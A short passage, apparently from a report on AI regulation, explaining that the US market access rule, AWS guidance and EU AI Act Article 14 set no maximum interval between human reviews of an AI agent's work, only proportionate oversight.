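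None of the other rules and guidance discussed here sets a maximum interval between reviews of an agent's work. The yearly review in the US market access rule covers brokers' automatic controls, not each day's trading. AWS advises companies to sort actions by risk and watch how many requests are waiting, but leaves the timing of reviews to them. A provider covered by Article 14 would have to show that its oversight was proportionate to the risk. A calculation of the largest possible loss between reviews would be relevant evidence, but the article doesn't specify an acceptable loss.
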